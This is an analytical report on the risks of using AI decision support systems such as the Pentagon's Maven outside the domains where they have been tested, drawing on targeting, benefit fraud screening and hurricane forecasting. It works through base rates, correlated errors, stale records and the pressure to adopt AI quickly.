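# Risks of using AI decision support outside its suitable domain, in military and civilian settings

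## What decision support systems do and what their suitable domain is

A decision support system is software that gathers and analyses information and may recommend an action, but formally leaves the decision to a person. Hospitals use such systems to flag patients who may be getting worse, welfare offices to pick out claims for checking, and weather services to forecast storms. A report by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) lists military uses, including decisions about whom or what to attack, whom to detain and for how long, and what strategy to follow.

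*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces decision support systems to the 1970s, when developers wrote intricate decision trees by hand. Machine learning has since let developers train these systems on data instead.

### From sensor to approval

Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, is the US military's main platform for combining intelligence data and preparing targets. The path of a single frame of drone video through Maven shows how the parts fit together. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reconstructs the workflow from public demonstrations, press reporting and unpublished company documents.

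The platform receives the frame along with many other feeds. The version at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. A computer-vision model, meaning software trained on labelled pictures, detects a shape, classifies it as, for example, a vehicle, and draws a yellow box around it on the user's screen. The platform combines this detection with radar returns, intercepted signals and other reports on a single map. An analyst can confirm or reject the label. If the vehicle becomes a target, an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or guns that could hit it, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. A person then orders the strike. After that approval, according to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), the software sends the target data and the fire order to the artillery unit.

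A benefit claim can go through much the same steps. Software pulls the claimant's income from a tax database, matches it to the claim, scores the claim for fraud risk and places it on a list. A caseworker then decides whether to stop the payment.

Before a person makes a decision, the software has already classified a shape as a vehicle, matched a radar return to it, and left other objects off the target list. Rosen and Anderson-Samways illustrate this with an invented case in their policy memo, *AI Decision Support Systems*. Analysts receive a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of civilian harm. When one target prepares to move, an analyst asks for options that use only forces already nearby. The software suggests a munition with a larger blast radius and gives a new harm estimate. The officers and a military lawyer make the decision, but they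 choose among options the software produced and rely on its figures.

CSIS takes a more favourable view, arguing that Maven can speed up targeting without loss of rigour because analysts no longer spend most of their time assembling data by hand. However, CSIS gives evidence only on speed and staff numbers, and no error rates. In a 2025 submission to the United Nations, the ICRC accepted that well-designed systems may reduce civilian harm if they support human decisions rather than replace them.

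### Different software, different weaknesses

The label "AI" covers several kinds of software. In a rule-based system, programmers write the rules themselves, such as raising an alert if an object flies at a certain speed on a certain course. Anyone with access can read the rules, but they fail on cases the programmers did not foresee. Developers train a classifier by giving it labelled examples and adjusting its internal numbers until its answers match the labels, so it contains no written rules like these. It then sorts new cases into categories, usually with a score, and its quality depends on the examples used in training.

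A large language model, the technology behind chatbots, is trained on huge and varied collections of text. It can summarise reports, answer questions in plain English and draft courses of action. This flexibility makes it hard to test, because it has no fixed task. It can also state falsehoods confidently, and Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) warn in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* that the reasons it gives for a recommendation may not reflect how it produced that recommendation.

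Wood and colleagues argue that a criticism of one kind of system often does not apply to another. Ethnic bias is a serious worry with face recognition. With software that translates and summarises intercepted speech, the worry is more likely to be that it will flag a harmless local expression as suspect. Maven combines computer vision, ranking algorithms and language models, so there is no single answer to whether it works.

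Human approval separates decision support from an autonomous weapon, which, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by an operator. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that US definitions depend on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the technology is. A single system can support decisions in one mode and act as an autonomous weapon in another. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point to Patriot and Aegis, air defence systems with rule-based software that the US military deployed in the 1980s. Operators could activate a mode in which these systems engaged incoming missiles and aircraft automatically.

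### What makes a domain suitable

A system's suitable domain is the set of tasks, data and conditions for which tests or experience have shown that it works well enough for the decision at stake. The domain therefore depends on the decision as well as the software. A detector that misses one vehicle in ten may be good enough for choosing which video an analyst should watch first, but it would be too unreliable for confirming that a street is empty before a strike.

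Probasco and colleagues, writing for military commanders, divide the problem into scope, data and human-machine interaction. Scope concerns how well people understand what the system should and should not do. A tool that calculates what ground a sniper can see from a given point has a narrow scope. At the other extreme, they place early demonstrations of language-model assistants that would identify enemy units, search the literature, propose plans and send commands to a drone. Users are likely to use such a "battle buddy" for tasks on which nobody has tested it.

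A system's suitable domain depends partly on whether its training data support its conclusions. A common cause of trouble is distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build a model and the data it receives in use. A model that finds flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston may not find them in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. It is therefore valuable to test a model on data from a different place or time than its training data, which is called external validation. War distorts data further because units with poor communications report their positions badly, one busy sensor can swamp the others, and enemies hide and deceive.

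Human-machine interaction covers how operators understand the output and what the person and machine can do together. Much of this depends on calibration, which is how closely the confidence of a system or person matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated classifier gives a thousand detections a confidence score of 90%, about 900 of them are correct. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco caution that real classifiers can give wrong answers high confidence scores.

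Under this framework, an organisation can check three conditions before it relies on a system: people agree on what a right answer would look like, the training data resemble the data in use, and users know the system's limits. Two more conditions concern the decision itself. Outcomes must become known soon enough for someone to correct errors, because without outcomes no one can measure the error rate or verify claims of accuracy. The remaining errors must also be tolerable, since a system makes some errors even inside its domain.

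The number of errors to expect depends partly on the base rate, which is how common the thing sought is among the cases examined. If one benefit claim in a thousand is fraudulent and a system wrongly flags one honest claim in a hundred, it will produce about ten of these false positives for every fraudulent claim it examines.

### Storm tracks and an adversary's intentions

Hurricane forecasting meets these conditions unusually well. The US National Hurricane Center issues a forecast for every tropical cyclone in its area every six hours, giving the storm's position and strength at set times up to five days ahead. After the season it compares each forecast with the track that analysts have reconstructed for the storm. The error is the distance between the forecast position and the actual one. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in the center's *Forecast Verification Report*, also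 give a measure of skill:

skill (%) = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

The baseline is a simple statistical model that uses past storms and the current storm's motion but no data on the present state of the atmosphere. In 2025 the center issued 240 Atlantic forecasts. Their average error at 12 hours was 20 nautical miles, with a skill of 52%, which implies that the baseline's average error was about 42 nautical miles.

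The center first used AI models in live operations that season, and the scoring covered them too. Google DeepMind's model was slightly more accurate than the official Atlantic track forecast from 12 to 72 hours ahead. Its lead has since grown. Michael Lowry reported in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) that through 6 September 2026, the model's five-day track forecasts were up to 30% better than the center's. Its forecasts of storm strength were only about as good as the center's.

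Forecasters still decide the official forecast. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett describes testing the AI tools before any operational use and then consulting them alongside the older physics-based models, whose errors differ. Hogsett also calls the official forecast more skilful than any individual model, but the National Hurricane Center's own track scores no longer fully support that claim. A better argument for the human role is steadiness, which officials need when they plan an evacuation. As Hurricane Lowell neared Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's forecast track jumped around from run to run, while the official track moved gradually east.

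Even in weather forecasting, AI is not suited to every task. The European weather centre's AI model predicted storm tracks well in 2025, but its intensity forecasts were worse than a simple climatological average because it vastly underestimated how strong storms would be. Constant scoring of the forecasts revealed the fault, and in August 2026 the developers introduced a correction that reduced the intensity error to a third of its previous size when they applied it to the 2025 storms. So far the correction covers only the single-run version of the model, not the sets of multiple runs that forecasters prefer. Storms more violent than any in the training data are a separate problem, which researchers have studied by leaving such storms out of training.

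Suppose a government wants software to predict what an adversary intends in an unprecedented crisis. There may be no right answer yet, because the adversary's leaders may not have decided what to do. Relevant examples are also scarce. Probasco and colleagues estimate that there are at most hundreds of recorded cases of an outcome such as an uprising, orders of magnitude fewer than there are of weather events. The adversary also has strong reasons to give false signals. Some uncertainty would remain however much data the software had, just as thousands of tosses can show that a coin is fair without making the next toss predictable.

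Feedback is also poor. If a warning leads a state to mobilise and no attack follows, the warning may have been false, or the mobilisation may have deterred the attack. The errors may be intolerable, especially in nuclear command, control and communications (the sensors, networks, people and procedures that a state uses to detect an attack and to order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons).

People are also bad at reading an adversary's mind, so a mediocre forecast might still beat an unaided guess. But nobody could show that it does without a record of scored predictions, and a crisis without precedent has none. For situations with little data, CSET, the Georgetown University centre that published a version of the same framework, considers traditional intelligence analysis potentially more valuable, because it can draw on a richer understanding of the context. Software can still suit some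 tasks in a crisis, such as predicting where a ballistic missile will land, which rests on well-understood physics, or counting vehicles in an image, which people can check.

### Three faults to keep apart

When a decision made with a decision support system goes wrong, the cause may be wrong input, a model used outside its suitable domain, or a sound output that someone misread.

Wrong input means that the data were false or out of date before any model processed them. For example, a database may still list a building as a barracks years after its use has changed, while every later step works as designed. Outdated information is the suspected fault in the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

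A model can also fail on accurate input. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give the example of an image classifier trained on winter or European scenes that has to find tanks in a desert. They group unrepresentative training data with sensor and feed failures as a data failure, but it fits better under use outside the suitable domain, because the desert image may be flawless and a better feed would not help.

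Misreading the output is the least visible of these faults. Probasco and colleagues compare two messages a system might display. The first gives a 90% chance of an uprising. The second reports that unrest followed within a certain number of weeks in 90% of past cases with the same indicators. Both can come from the same calculation, but only the second makes clear that the figure describes past cases, which may not resemble the present one. A caseworker who treats a high risk score as a finding of fraud makes a similar mistake.

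A stale record needs updating, a model outside its domain needs retesting or withdrawal from the task, and a misread output calls for better training or a clearer display. Users can also rely on a system too much or too little. Experimenters have repeatedly measured automation bias, which is following a machine's advice when it is wrong, or missing a problem because the machine raised no alert. This bias lets bad input and bad classifications affect the decision. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice when it is right, so users lose the benefit of a good system.

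### How widely armed forces use them

Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that it had about 50,000 by January 2026, and that on 22 September the Pentagon official James Mazol put the number at over 100,000. Mazol linked the growth to the war with Iran. Not all of these users handle targets, since Maven now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting, according to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026). Each of these tasks has its own data and tolerance for error, so a good record in one does not establish that Maven is suitable for another.

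Access to the Maven Smart System is still widening. Since 1 October 2026, authorised personnel at every level of the Marine Corps commands covered by the scheme have been able to get accounts (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). The Coast Guard included Maven in its November plans. Ukraine has adopted the Delta system, Israel has adopted Gospel and Lavender, and China is experimenting with systems for both tactical and strategic decisions.

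## Why the wish for speed can push AI into unsuitable uses

Armed forces want decision support systems largely to decide faster. Critics worry that this wish leads them to use the software where it does not work well. They argue that deciding faster than an opponent is an advantage, that speed is often easier to measure than accuracy, that waiting becomes riskier when rivals adopt AI, and that people who have a tool that works on one task extend it to others. If all this is true, organisations will tend to put fast tools to new uses before anyone has shown that the tools suit those uses.

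### Deciding faster than an opponent

The idea that speed wins fights owes much to John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who wanted to explain success in air combat during the Korean War. Boyd described fighting as a loop of observing, orienting (working out what the observations mean), deciding and acting. A pilot who completes the loop sooner changes the situation while the opponent is still responding to the old one. Wood and colleagues point out that decision support systems mainly speed up observing and orienting, because they sort raw intelligence and assemble a picture of the battlefield.

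Boyd's loop has shaped several generations of US doctrine. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports that, under this doctrine, success often depends on completing the loop "faster and more accurately" than the adversary. Officials tend to promise both, as Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defence, did in 2023 when she said that AI could make commanders' decisions faster and more accurate. But speed and accuracy can conflict, and a commander who misreads the situation gains nothing by acting on the mistake sooner.

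The advantage of speed also depends on having an opponent who is reacting at the same time, as in a dogfight or an artillery duel. A building that has stood in the same place for years is not such an opponent. Stewart and Hinds, a military adviser and a legal adviser at the ICRC, quote planning doctrine under which there is little excuse for hasty planning when time is available and acting sooner brings no advantage.

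The claim that faster decisions bring a military advantage rests mostly on theory and combat experience, not on measured comparisons of fast and slow headquarters. Even so, some critics of military AI accept it, including Rosen and Anderson-Samways, who want much stronger safeguards but grant that a shorter decision loop can bring a decisive advantage in intense wars or against an opponent of similar strength. Annett goes further in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military* and expects differences in decision-making ability and speed to be decisive in general. This forecast is least convincing for decisions made without time pressure.

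### What gets counted

Software can log how long a decision took, but checking whether it was right means establishing what was at the target, often in enemy territory and after a bomb has destroyed the evidence. This probably helps explain why public claims for Maven are mostly about speed and volume.

CSIS reports that Maven increased the number of targets the US could strike in a day tenfold. An anonymous official credits language models with a further fivefold gain in targeting speed. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people performed as well as one of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. Harper reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, cited 13,000 targets struck in 38 days of the war with Iran as a success for AI. None of these figures measures how many targets were correctly identified.

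The Pentagon's own management targets also favor speed. In January the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, issued an AI strategy as a memo from its secretary, Pete Hegseth. He ordered monthly reports on how quickly each of the strategy's seven leading projects deploys its tools and how long its operational cycles take. Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that this measures success by the rate of adoption and not by reliability. The criticism goes slightly too far, because Hegseth also asked for measures of "mission impact" and benchmarks of model objectivity. But the memo sets no maximum error rate for targeting or planning tools.

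This is good evidence that speed gets more public attention than accuracy, but weaker evidence about what happens in private, since armed forces may keep secret records of their mistakes. Accuracy need not be neglected. The National Hurricane Center publishes its errors every year because it chose to build a system for measuring them.

### The race to adopt

Hegseth's memo describes military AI as a race "for the foreseeable future, and therefore speed wins". It tells the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI systems that don't fully behave as the people in charge of them intend. The US Navy has adopted the same trade-off in its strategy, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon’s new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*.

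Hegseth wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. He lists testing and certification among the areas where the department must remove "blockers", and he created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. One of the seven projects will develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike.

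The Decoder reports that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for generative AI, went from 80,000 users at its launch in December 2025 to 1.5 million daily users in June 2026. In November the Pentagon renamed the office that runs Maven the Super Intelligence Office. The office's job is to give troops AI tools "at speed and scale", according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

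Most of this language is about how fast the Pentagon adopts AI, not how fast an officer decides on a strike. The two can differ, since an army could quickly adopt a tool that gives its staff more time to think. Fast adoption matters because an organisation learns what a system is suitable for by testing it, and 30 days leaves little time for that. Replacing models often makes this harder, since test results for one model may not hold for the next. For instance, Anthropic's Claude has powered Maven's language tools, but after a contract dispute the Pentagon planned to move all its classified AI work to other companies' models by October, DefenseScoop reported.

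FPRI's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026) offers a reasonable defence of moving fast, suggesting that the US could overtake China by learning faster and more quickly replacing tools that do not work. Hegseth similarly wants feedback from users within days. This approach should work well where failures show up quickly, as when a supply forecast is wrong and a unit runs out of fuel, but it will work badly where users never learn that the tool was wrong.

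Chinese officers make similar arguments for speed. Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the Chinese army's engineering university, wrote this year that algorithms should produce optimal plans and that AI should automate decisions in real time. In the same journal, other military scholars recommended using algorithms to help commanders process information and draw up plans. The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) summarises both articles in *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах* and notes that Xi Jinping called in July for wider military use of AI.

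Some Chinese military writing is more cautious. PLA Daily's *透视智能化作战指挥的不确定性* (2026), an article on uncertainty in AI-assisted command, says that AI widens perception and speeds up calculation. But it argues that uncertainty remains at every link in the chain of command and is harder to see. Western critics have much the same worry.

These articles show what some Chinese officers want, but they are not evidence of what Chinese units can do. How risky it is to wait depends on whether the rival's systems work. An army that relies on bad targeting software will waste ammunition and misread the battlefield, so its haste is no reason to copy it. But outsiders usually cannot tell whether such software works, so a government may judge, without firm evidence, that falling behind is the worse risk.

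In the Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy*, one team argued that the stakes of competition between great powers are so high that an imperfect strategy today is better than a perfect one tomorrow. The other team replied that speed and innovation do not produce security by themselves.

### How Maven took on new tasks

Project Maven began in 2017, when the US military was collecting far more drone video than its analysts could watch. Its software now covers every step from detection to fire order, and it also helps staff decide which intelligence they may share with allies. Stanley said in March 2026 that getting from a detection to a strike used to take eight or nine systems, and people had to move detections between them by hand.

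Maven has since spread further. In September, Stanley said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). Besides logistics and budgeting, Edwards lists modelling, simulation and tracking where forces are among its uses. DefenseScoop reports that the Marine Corps is also putting its mandatory new app for situation reports on the platform.

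In March, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a program of record, which gives it stable funding. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that the order was meant to speed up AI-enabled decision-making.

The wish for speed helps to explain why AI spreads into unsuitable uses. When software finds possible targets ten times faster, detections pile up for the people who handle the next step, and that step becomes the obvious one to automate. Extending the software also takes little extra effort once the data, accounts and training are in place.

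A tool can be extended to new uses without being misused. Software that tracks ammunition does not depend on Maven's vehicle detector, and a supply officer can check its figures by counting the shells. Stanley told a conference in September that the Pentagon was "really good" at tactical uses but not at connecting its supply data. That is a fair reason to work on connecting the data.

Using AI to interpret things is more doubtful than using it to detect them. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models can help analysts interpret what an adversary intends. Such an interpretation is harder to check than a vehicle count, which an analyst can compare with the picture, because no picture shows an intention and there are few past cases to compare it with. An analyst who has seen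 correct counts all week may trust the interpretation more than it deserves, although this is conjecture about Maven's users that the public record does not confirm.

The extension of tools to new tasks is the best documented of the argument's four parts, but there is little evidence on how well Maven performs each new task.

### Where the saved time goes

Speed can reduce the attention each decision gets. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets a day and 20 reviewers each work 12 hours. Together they have 20 × 12 × 60 = 14,400 minutes, or 14.4 minutes for each target. If the software proposes 3,000 targets a day and the number of reviewers stays the same, each target gets 4.8 minutes. Restoring the original time would take 60 reviewers.

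Some targets need much more time than the average. If one target in ten needs a full hour because civilians may live nearby, these cases take 6,000 minutes at 1,000 targets a day, which leaves a little over nine minutes for each of the others. At 3,000 targets a day, they would take 18,000 minutes, more than the whole team has.

But faster software can also give reviewers more time to think. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said in an interview that analysts used to spend about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. He was speaking from memory, but if reviewers split their 14.4 minutes that way, they would spend about 14 minutes gathering data and 26 seconds judging the target.

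If software cuts the gathering to four minutes, reviewers have more than ten minutes to judge each target at 1,000 targets a day. At 3,000 they have 48 seconds, which is very short but almost twice what they had before. They have less time than they started with only when the number exceeds about 3,250 a day.

Speeding up one stage of targeting improves decisions when people use the saved time for checking, but it can make them worse when commanders use the time to process more targets. More targets also mean more mistakes, even if the quality of review does not fall. If reviewers wrongly approve 2% of the targets they see, they make 20 such mistakes when they review 1,000 targets a day and 60 when they review 3,000.

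The same pressure for speed can arise in a benefits office that has a backlog of claims and a fixed number of caseworkers, even though it has no opponent to outpace.

The time AI saves may go to handling more work rather than to checking results. Klaus, in *Transcending weapon systems*, describes what he calls acceleration pressure. Once software makes a fast pace possible, that pace becomes the standard, and staff who want to stop and check a result may face pressure or even bullying from their colleagues. This is a plausible prediction that Klaus bases on reasoning about military culture, not on a survey or experiment. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) describes a related problem in military robotics, a complex trade-off between using AI's speed and keeping human control within the decision cycle.

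Another objection, from Stewart and Hinds, is that time saved early in the process may not help at the end. On 29 August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians. The head of US Central Command later said his forces had lacked time to develop a "pattern of life", a record of who comes and goes around a possible target and when. Software cannot shorten this work, because observing a day of activity takes a day. Older video would not have helped much either, because the Taliban takeover and the evacuation had changed how people in the city behaved.

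### The case for speed

The Kabul strike also shows why commanders fear delay. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 US service members and many more Afghans at the airport, and the officers believed another attack was coming. They were wrong about the car they hit, but if they had been right, waiting for more information could have led to many deaths.

Slow decisions also lead to deaths in more ordinary situations. Troops under artillery fire need the enemy guns found quickly, and air defence crews may have only seconds before a missile arrives. In these situations, a system that is right most of the time may be better than a careful analyst who answers too late.

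Sometimes data goes unanalyzed unless a fast machine processes it. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, some drones filmed around the clock and nobody ever watched the footage. In 2022 an executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's images. Even an imperfect detector that picks out what to look at first can therefore lead people to examine images that nobody would otherwise have seen. Stewart and Hinds partly agree, since collecting information faster and more widely could help show where civilians are.

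Commanders also have good reasons to reject unreliable tools. They answer for failed missions, and a false target wastes ammunition and may expose their own troops. According to Stanley, operational units rework their procedures when they receive new algorithms. These safeguards depend on commanders finding out about the errors. They learn that a tool has missed an enemy gun when the gun fires, but if the tool labels a clinic as a command post, the strike may look like a success from the air, and the commander may go on trusting the tool.

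The strongest argument for AI may be that it can give people more time to think. If software spots a threat an hour earlier, a commander has another hour to watch, warn civilians or find an option that does not involve force. Staff can also spend their day debating what the data mean if software assembles the data for them.

Stewart and Hinds doubt that the gain is so simple, because planners come to understand a situation partly by working through it. Officers who receive a finished plan may therefore know less about its weaknesses than officers who wrote one. This concern seems justified for tasks such as comparing courses of action, but much less serious when software only copies radar tracks onto a map, since few people learn much from doing that by hand. An army that wants more time for thought would do best to automate the copying first and be slower to automate the comparison.

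### AI in the decision to go to war

The scholarly case for using AI in decisions about whether to go to war depends much less on speed. A small group of political leaders usually makes such a decision, with senior commanders advising on the adversary's capabilities, the available options and their possible consequences. Except in extreme cases such as a nuclear warning, these leaders often have days or weeks to decide.

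The case for AI decision support begins with the limits of human judgement. People look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, give too much weight to whatever is most striking and misremember past events. Experienced commanders also rely on intuition to see almost at once what matters in a complicated situation. This intuition is often good, but it is specific to one field and takes long practice in conditions where people can fail safely and learn why a plan worked. People get very little such practice in deciding whether to start a war.

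Software could help fill these gaps by finding a relevant report that the staff had forgotten, pointing out an option they had not considered, or letting commanders rehearse crises in a simulation. Supporters of the idea present these as possible benefits alongside serious risks, including automation bias and the loss of skills, and do not claim to have shown that the benefits are greater.

The case is stronger for some of these uses than for others. An adviser can read a forgotten report and judge whether it matters, and can discuss a neglected option with colleagues. A rehearsal is harder to judge, because it is useful only if the simulated adversary behaves roughly as the real one would. Wars are rare and start for different reasons, so commanders have little experience to inform their intuition, and developers have little data for building the simulation.

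## How faulty information spreads through a decision process

A small fault at the start of a decision process can lead to a confident but wrong recommendation at the end, even if nobody makes a large mistake. Simple calculations with invented numbers show how this happens, and some real cases follow the same pattern, including a 1999 bombing that involved no AI.

### How often a flag is right

Suppose a detector examines 10,000 sites, 200 of which are military. It flags 95% of the military sites and wrongly flags 3% of the others. That makes 190 correct flags and 294 false positives, so only 39% of the flagged sites are military.

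This result surprises people because it is easy to confuse two percentages. The 95% is the share of military sites that the detector flags, but a commander needs to know what share of the flagged sites are military. Bayes' rule gives that figure:

share of flags that are right = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, s is the share of military sites that the detector flags, and f is the share of other sites that it wrongly flags. The top of the fraction is the share of all sites that are both military and flagged, and the bottom is the share of all sites that are flagged. With these numbers the result is 0.019 / (0.019 + 0.0294), or 39%.

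Suppose an army takes the detector to a region with unfamiliar buildings, where it wrongly flags 10% of civilian sites. If nothing else changes, it produces 190 correct flags and 980 false ones, so only 16% of its flags are correct. Each flag looks the same on the screen as before. The total number of flags rises from 484 to 1,170, but an analyst who sees one site at a time may not notice, and a commander may conclude that the region is full of targets. Probasco and colleagues caution that operators can sometimes easily see that a system is performing worse in a new setting, but not always.

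Flags can also become less reliable even when the detector works as well as before. If it keeps its original error rates but only 50 of the 10,000 sites are military, about 14% of its flags are correct. Similarly, real missile attacks are so rare that even a very good sensor can produce mostly false warnings.

Flags that are mostly wrong can still be useful. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* gives the example of fire alarms, which are mostly false but cause little trouble compared with the lives a real one saves. The detector in the first example cuts 10,000 sites to 484 and misses only ten military ones. This makes it good for choosing where to send a drone next, but most of the sites it flags are not military, so it is a terrible way to choose what to bomb.

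In war, the base rate and error rates needed for these calculations are often unknown. In 2012 the US National Security Agency (NSA) tested software for finding Al Qaeda couriers among about 55 million mobile phones in Pakistan. According to the agency's slides, published in The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), the best version wrongly flagged 0.008% of phones at a setting that missed half the couriers. That rate would produce about 4,400 false positives. If there were 100 couriers among the users, the software would find 50, and about 1% of its flags would be correct.

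Even the 0.008% figure is uncertain. The agency measured it on 100,000 randomly chosen phones, so it represents about eight phones, and the calculation assumed that none of the 100,000 belonged to a courier. The agency had only seven known couriers from which to estimate how many the software would miss. The results are marked preliminary in the slides, which do not show that anyone used the list to choose targets for strikes.

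### When several checks amount to one

Adding checks does not protect against an error in data they all rely on, though it makes people more confident in the result. Suppose three checks each err 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three err together in 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125 of cases, or once in 8,000. But if all three rely on the same database, and its records are out of date for 5% of sites, they err together about once in 20 cases, as often as a single check would.

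Many real checks fall between these extremes. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) uses a simple statistical model in which each check's errors depend partly on a factor shared by all the checks and partly on chance. If the underlying correlation between any two checks is 0.5, three checks that each err 5% of the time will all err together in about 1 in 200 cases. That is a tenth of the error rate from relying on one record, but 40 times the rate calculated for independent checks.

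The US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade on 7 May 1999 shows how checks can share a fault. The bombing killed three people (FAS, *May 2000 News*, 2000). The CIA had meant to hit the headquarters of a Yugoslav military procurement agency. In *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999), CIA director Tenet told Congress that an intelligence officer had the agency's street address but not its coordinates, and tried to work them out with a land-navigation method that gives only approximate locations. The officer picked the embassy by mistake, about 300 metres from the right building.

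None of the reviews that followed could have caught the mistake, although they appeared to add several layers of protection. Staff searched several databases for embassies, hospitals and other protected buildings near the target, but every database that listed the embassy still had its pre-1996 address, about four miles away. Other reviewers compared the target's coordinates with those an analyst had already put into a database, which Tenet called a "circular process".

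Better information was available. US officials had visited the new embassy, and a 1997 intelligence report gave its correct address, but nobody had entered the address in the databases or asked the officials about the target. One officer outside the targeting team remembered that the procurement agency was a block away from the chosen building, and he phoned the task force in Naples three days before the strike. When he called again on the day of the bombing, the aircraft was already on its way. His memory was an independent source, but no procedure got his information to the people who could have stopped the strike.

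An organisation can face the same problem if it uses several language models to check one another. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Some agreement is unavoidable when there are only a few answers to choose from, but these shared errors made the majority answer less accurate than the best single model, at 84.3% compared with 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer.

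Models also share errors when they estimate numbers. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models made rough estimates of unknown quantities. The average errors of any two models on the same questions had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 by measures that give less weight to extreme cases. Averaging 15 independent estimates would have cut the error to about a quarter, but averaging the models' estimates on one set of questions did not reduce their shared bias at all. Averaging repeated answers from one model removes random variation but not the error it makes every time.

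Using better models may not prevent shared errors, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tended to have more of their errors in common. These tests used exam questions and estimates rather than targeting decisions, but they are a good reason not to treat agreement between models as independent confirmation.

Human review can help a great deal when the reviewer has other information. Suppose an analyst checks the 484 flagged sites against fresh reports from the ground, approves 90% of the military sites and wrongly approves 10% of the civilian ones. The approved sites then include 171 military sites and about 29 civilian ones, so 85% are military. In the region where the detector works badly, the same review raises the military share from 16% to 64%.

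This assumes that the analyst's mistakes are independent of the detector's. An analyst who sees only the same blurred image, already labeled, is likely to approve many of the civilian sites that the detector mislabeled. If the analyst approves everything, the figure stays at 39%.

### How doubts and dates get lost

Suppose an analyst writes in 2016 that a compound is "possibly" a barracks, because one informant thought so. A colleague enters the assessment in a database that has a field for the type of building but none for doubt. Years later, software combines the entry with a new picture of a truck outside, gives the site a score and dates the combined record by the picture. A language model then summarises the record as "an active barracks". The summary leaves out the informant, the word "possibly" and the 2016 date of the original assessment.

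When a record's date is missing, a user cannot tell whether it is one year old or ten, and the difference matters a lot. If 3% of buildings change use each year, a record that was right when it was made has a 3% chance of being wrong after one year and a 26% chance after ten (1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.26). This calculation assumes a steady rate of change and no updates, and war could make records go out of date much faster. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, argue that targeting software passed on a stale record of this kind at Minab.

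Uncertainty also accumulates when one inference depends on another. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, by Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm in war, follows a fictional man called Christo. His phone enters a building under surveillance and sends a message. Software translates part of the message as "launching soon", and no human translator is available. Software then uses telecoms records to match the phone to Christo, and a drone films people loading crates onto trucks outside.

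Suppose each of four claims has a 90% chance of being true: the translation is right, Christo is the one carrying the phone, the message is about an attack, and the crates hold weapons. If these are independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 66%. A screen that shows only the 90% for the weapons leaves out most of the doubt. But the claims may support one another. If the crates hold weapons, the message is more likely to be about an attack, which makes the combined chance higher than 66%.

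People failed to pass on doubts in this way long before language models existed. Three CIA meetings reviewed the Belgrade target, but nobody explained or questioned how the officer had located it. The target package therefore contained no warning about the location, and reviewers at the Pentagon and the US command in Europe accepted the wrong location as accurate.

Language models can make claims sound more certain in many documents at once. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five models, most of them small, to reword scientific findings and radiology notes. One note gave a lung disease as one possible explanation for an empty space on a chest scan, but the model's version presented the disease as the cause. Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to make a text sound more certain as to make it sound less certain.

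Increases in certainty can build up when models reword each other's work. With the radiology notes, one Claude model had raised the certainty of 20% of the texts after one rewording and 40% after five. With scientific findings, most of the change came in the first rewording. Instructions to preserve the original level of certainty reduced the problem but did not remove it.

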